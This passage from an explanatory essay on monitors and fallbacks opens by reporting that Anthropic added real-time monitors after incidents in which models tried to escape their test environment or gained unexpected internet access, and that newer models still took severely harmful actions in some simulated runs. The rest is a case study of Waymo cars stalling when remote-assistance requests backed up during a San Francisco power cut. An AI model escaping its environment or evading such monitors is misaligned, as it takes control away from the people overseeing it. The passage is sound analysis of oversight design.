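Anthropic also added real-time monitors. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, they block the action, end the task and alert a person. Previously, the company generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the tests had run. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident disclosed by then had gone undetected for about three months. In Anthropic's own tests, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But the company built them after those incidents, so these results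 don't show how well they would detect something new.

Newer models have also improved, but they are not safe enough to do without the other measures. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Monitors and fallbacks also have design ranges. For example, a common fallback for an uncertain machine is to stop and ask a person, which works as long as somebody answers promptly.

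On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from staff that it was safe to go. Waymo said in a filing with the California regulator that the cars wait for a reply, which usually comes quickly. It had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. So many requests arrived together that a backlog built up,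 and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask once an hour at unrelated times, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

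The fallback depended on few cars needing help at the same time, but a single cause affected them all, just as dust affected both of the delivery robot's wheel counters. A citywide problem can also prevent cars from asking for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

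Checking each car against its operational design domain might not have revealed the problem. The cars were built to handle dark signals, and a car could be right about the signal and its surroundings and still get stuck. The failed assumption was about Waymo's staff and the rest of the fleet. Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), also saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

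The cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS pointed out that remote staff might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

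It is unclear how much harm the stopped cars did. A Waymo representative told the regulator that they had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a city hearing in March, a member of the city's board of supervisors described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a hearing and said that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. This second fallback was overloaded at the same time as the first.

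### When to stop

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the December outage, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but cars will also act on their own judgement more often when it is wrong. For example, police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the outage, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop would be following the wrong rule.

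The right balance between going and stopping depends on the harm each could do. Let *p* be the probability that the car is wrong to believe it can go safely, *H* the harm if it is wrong and goes, and *D* the harm from stopping to ask. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than *D*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *D*/*H*. If *H* is 1,000 and *D* is 1, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 0.1%. If a power cut raises *D* to 50 because the stopped car would block a junction for several minutes, the threshold rises to 5%. A car with a 1% chance of being wrong should stop on an ordinary day but keep going in the power cut.

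No car can work out *D* from its own situation alone, because the harm done by stopping depends on how many other cars have stopped. Someone has to monitor the whole fleet, and may have to change the rule for all the cars during an emergency. The probability *p* may also rise in a power cut, when other drivers behave less predictably, so a higher threshold doesn't always mean the car should go.

In the Cruise collision, by contrast, moving was more dangerous than staying put. The car would have blocked a lane if it had stayed where it was, but it moved on a false belief and dragged a woman along the road. Making cars more decisive in general would help at a dark junction but be dangerous after a crash, so designers need to set the threshold for acting separately for each kind of decision.

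Designers can also make stopping less disruptive. During the outage, Waymo eventually instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A car waiting at the kerb blocks less traffic than one in a junction, so it can request help more often without causing as much disruption. But the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, so a car must first establish that nobody is underneath.
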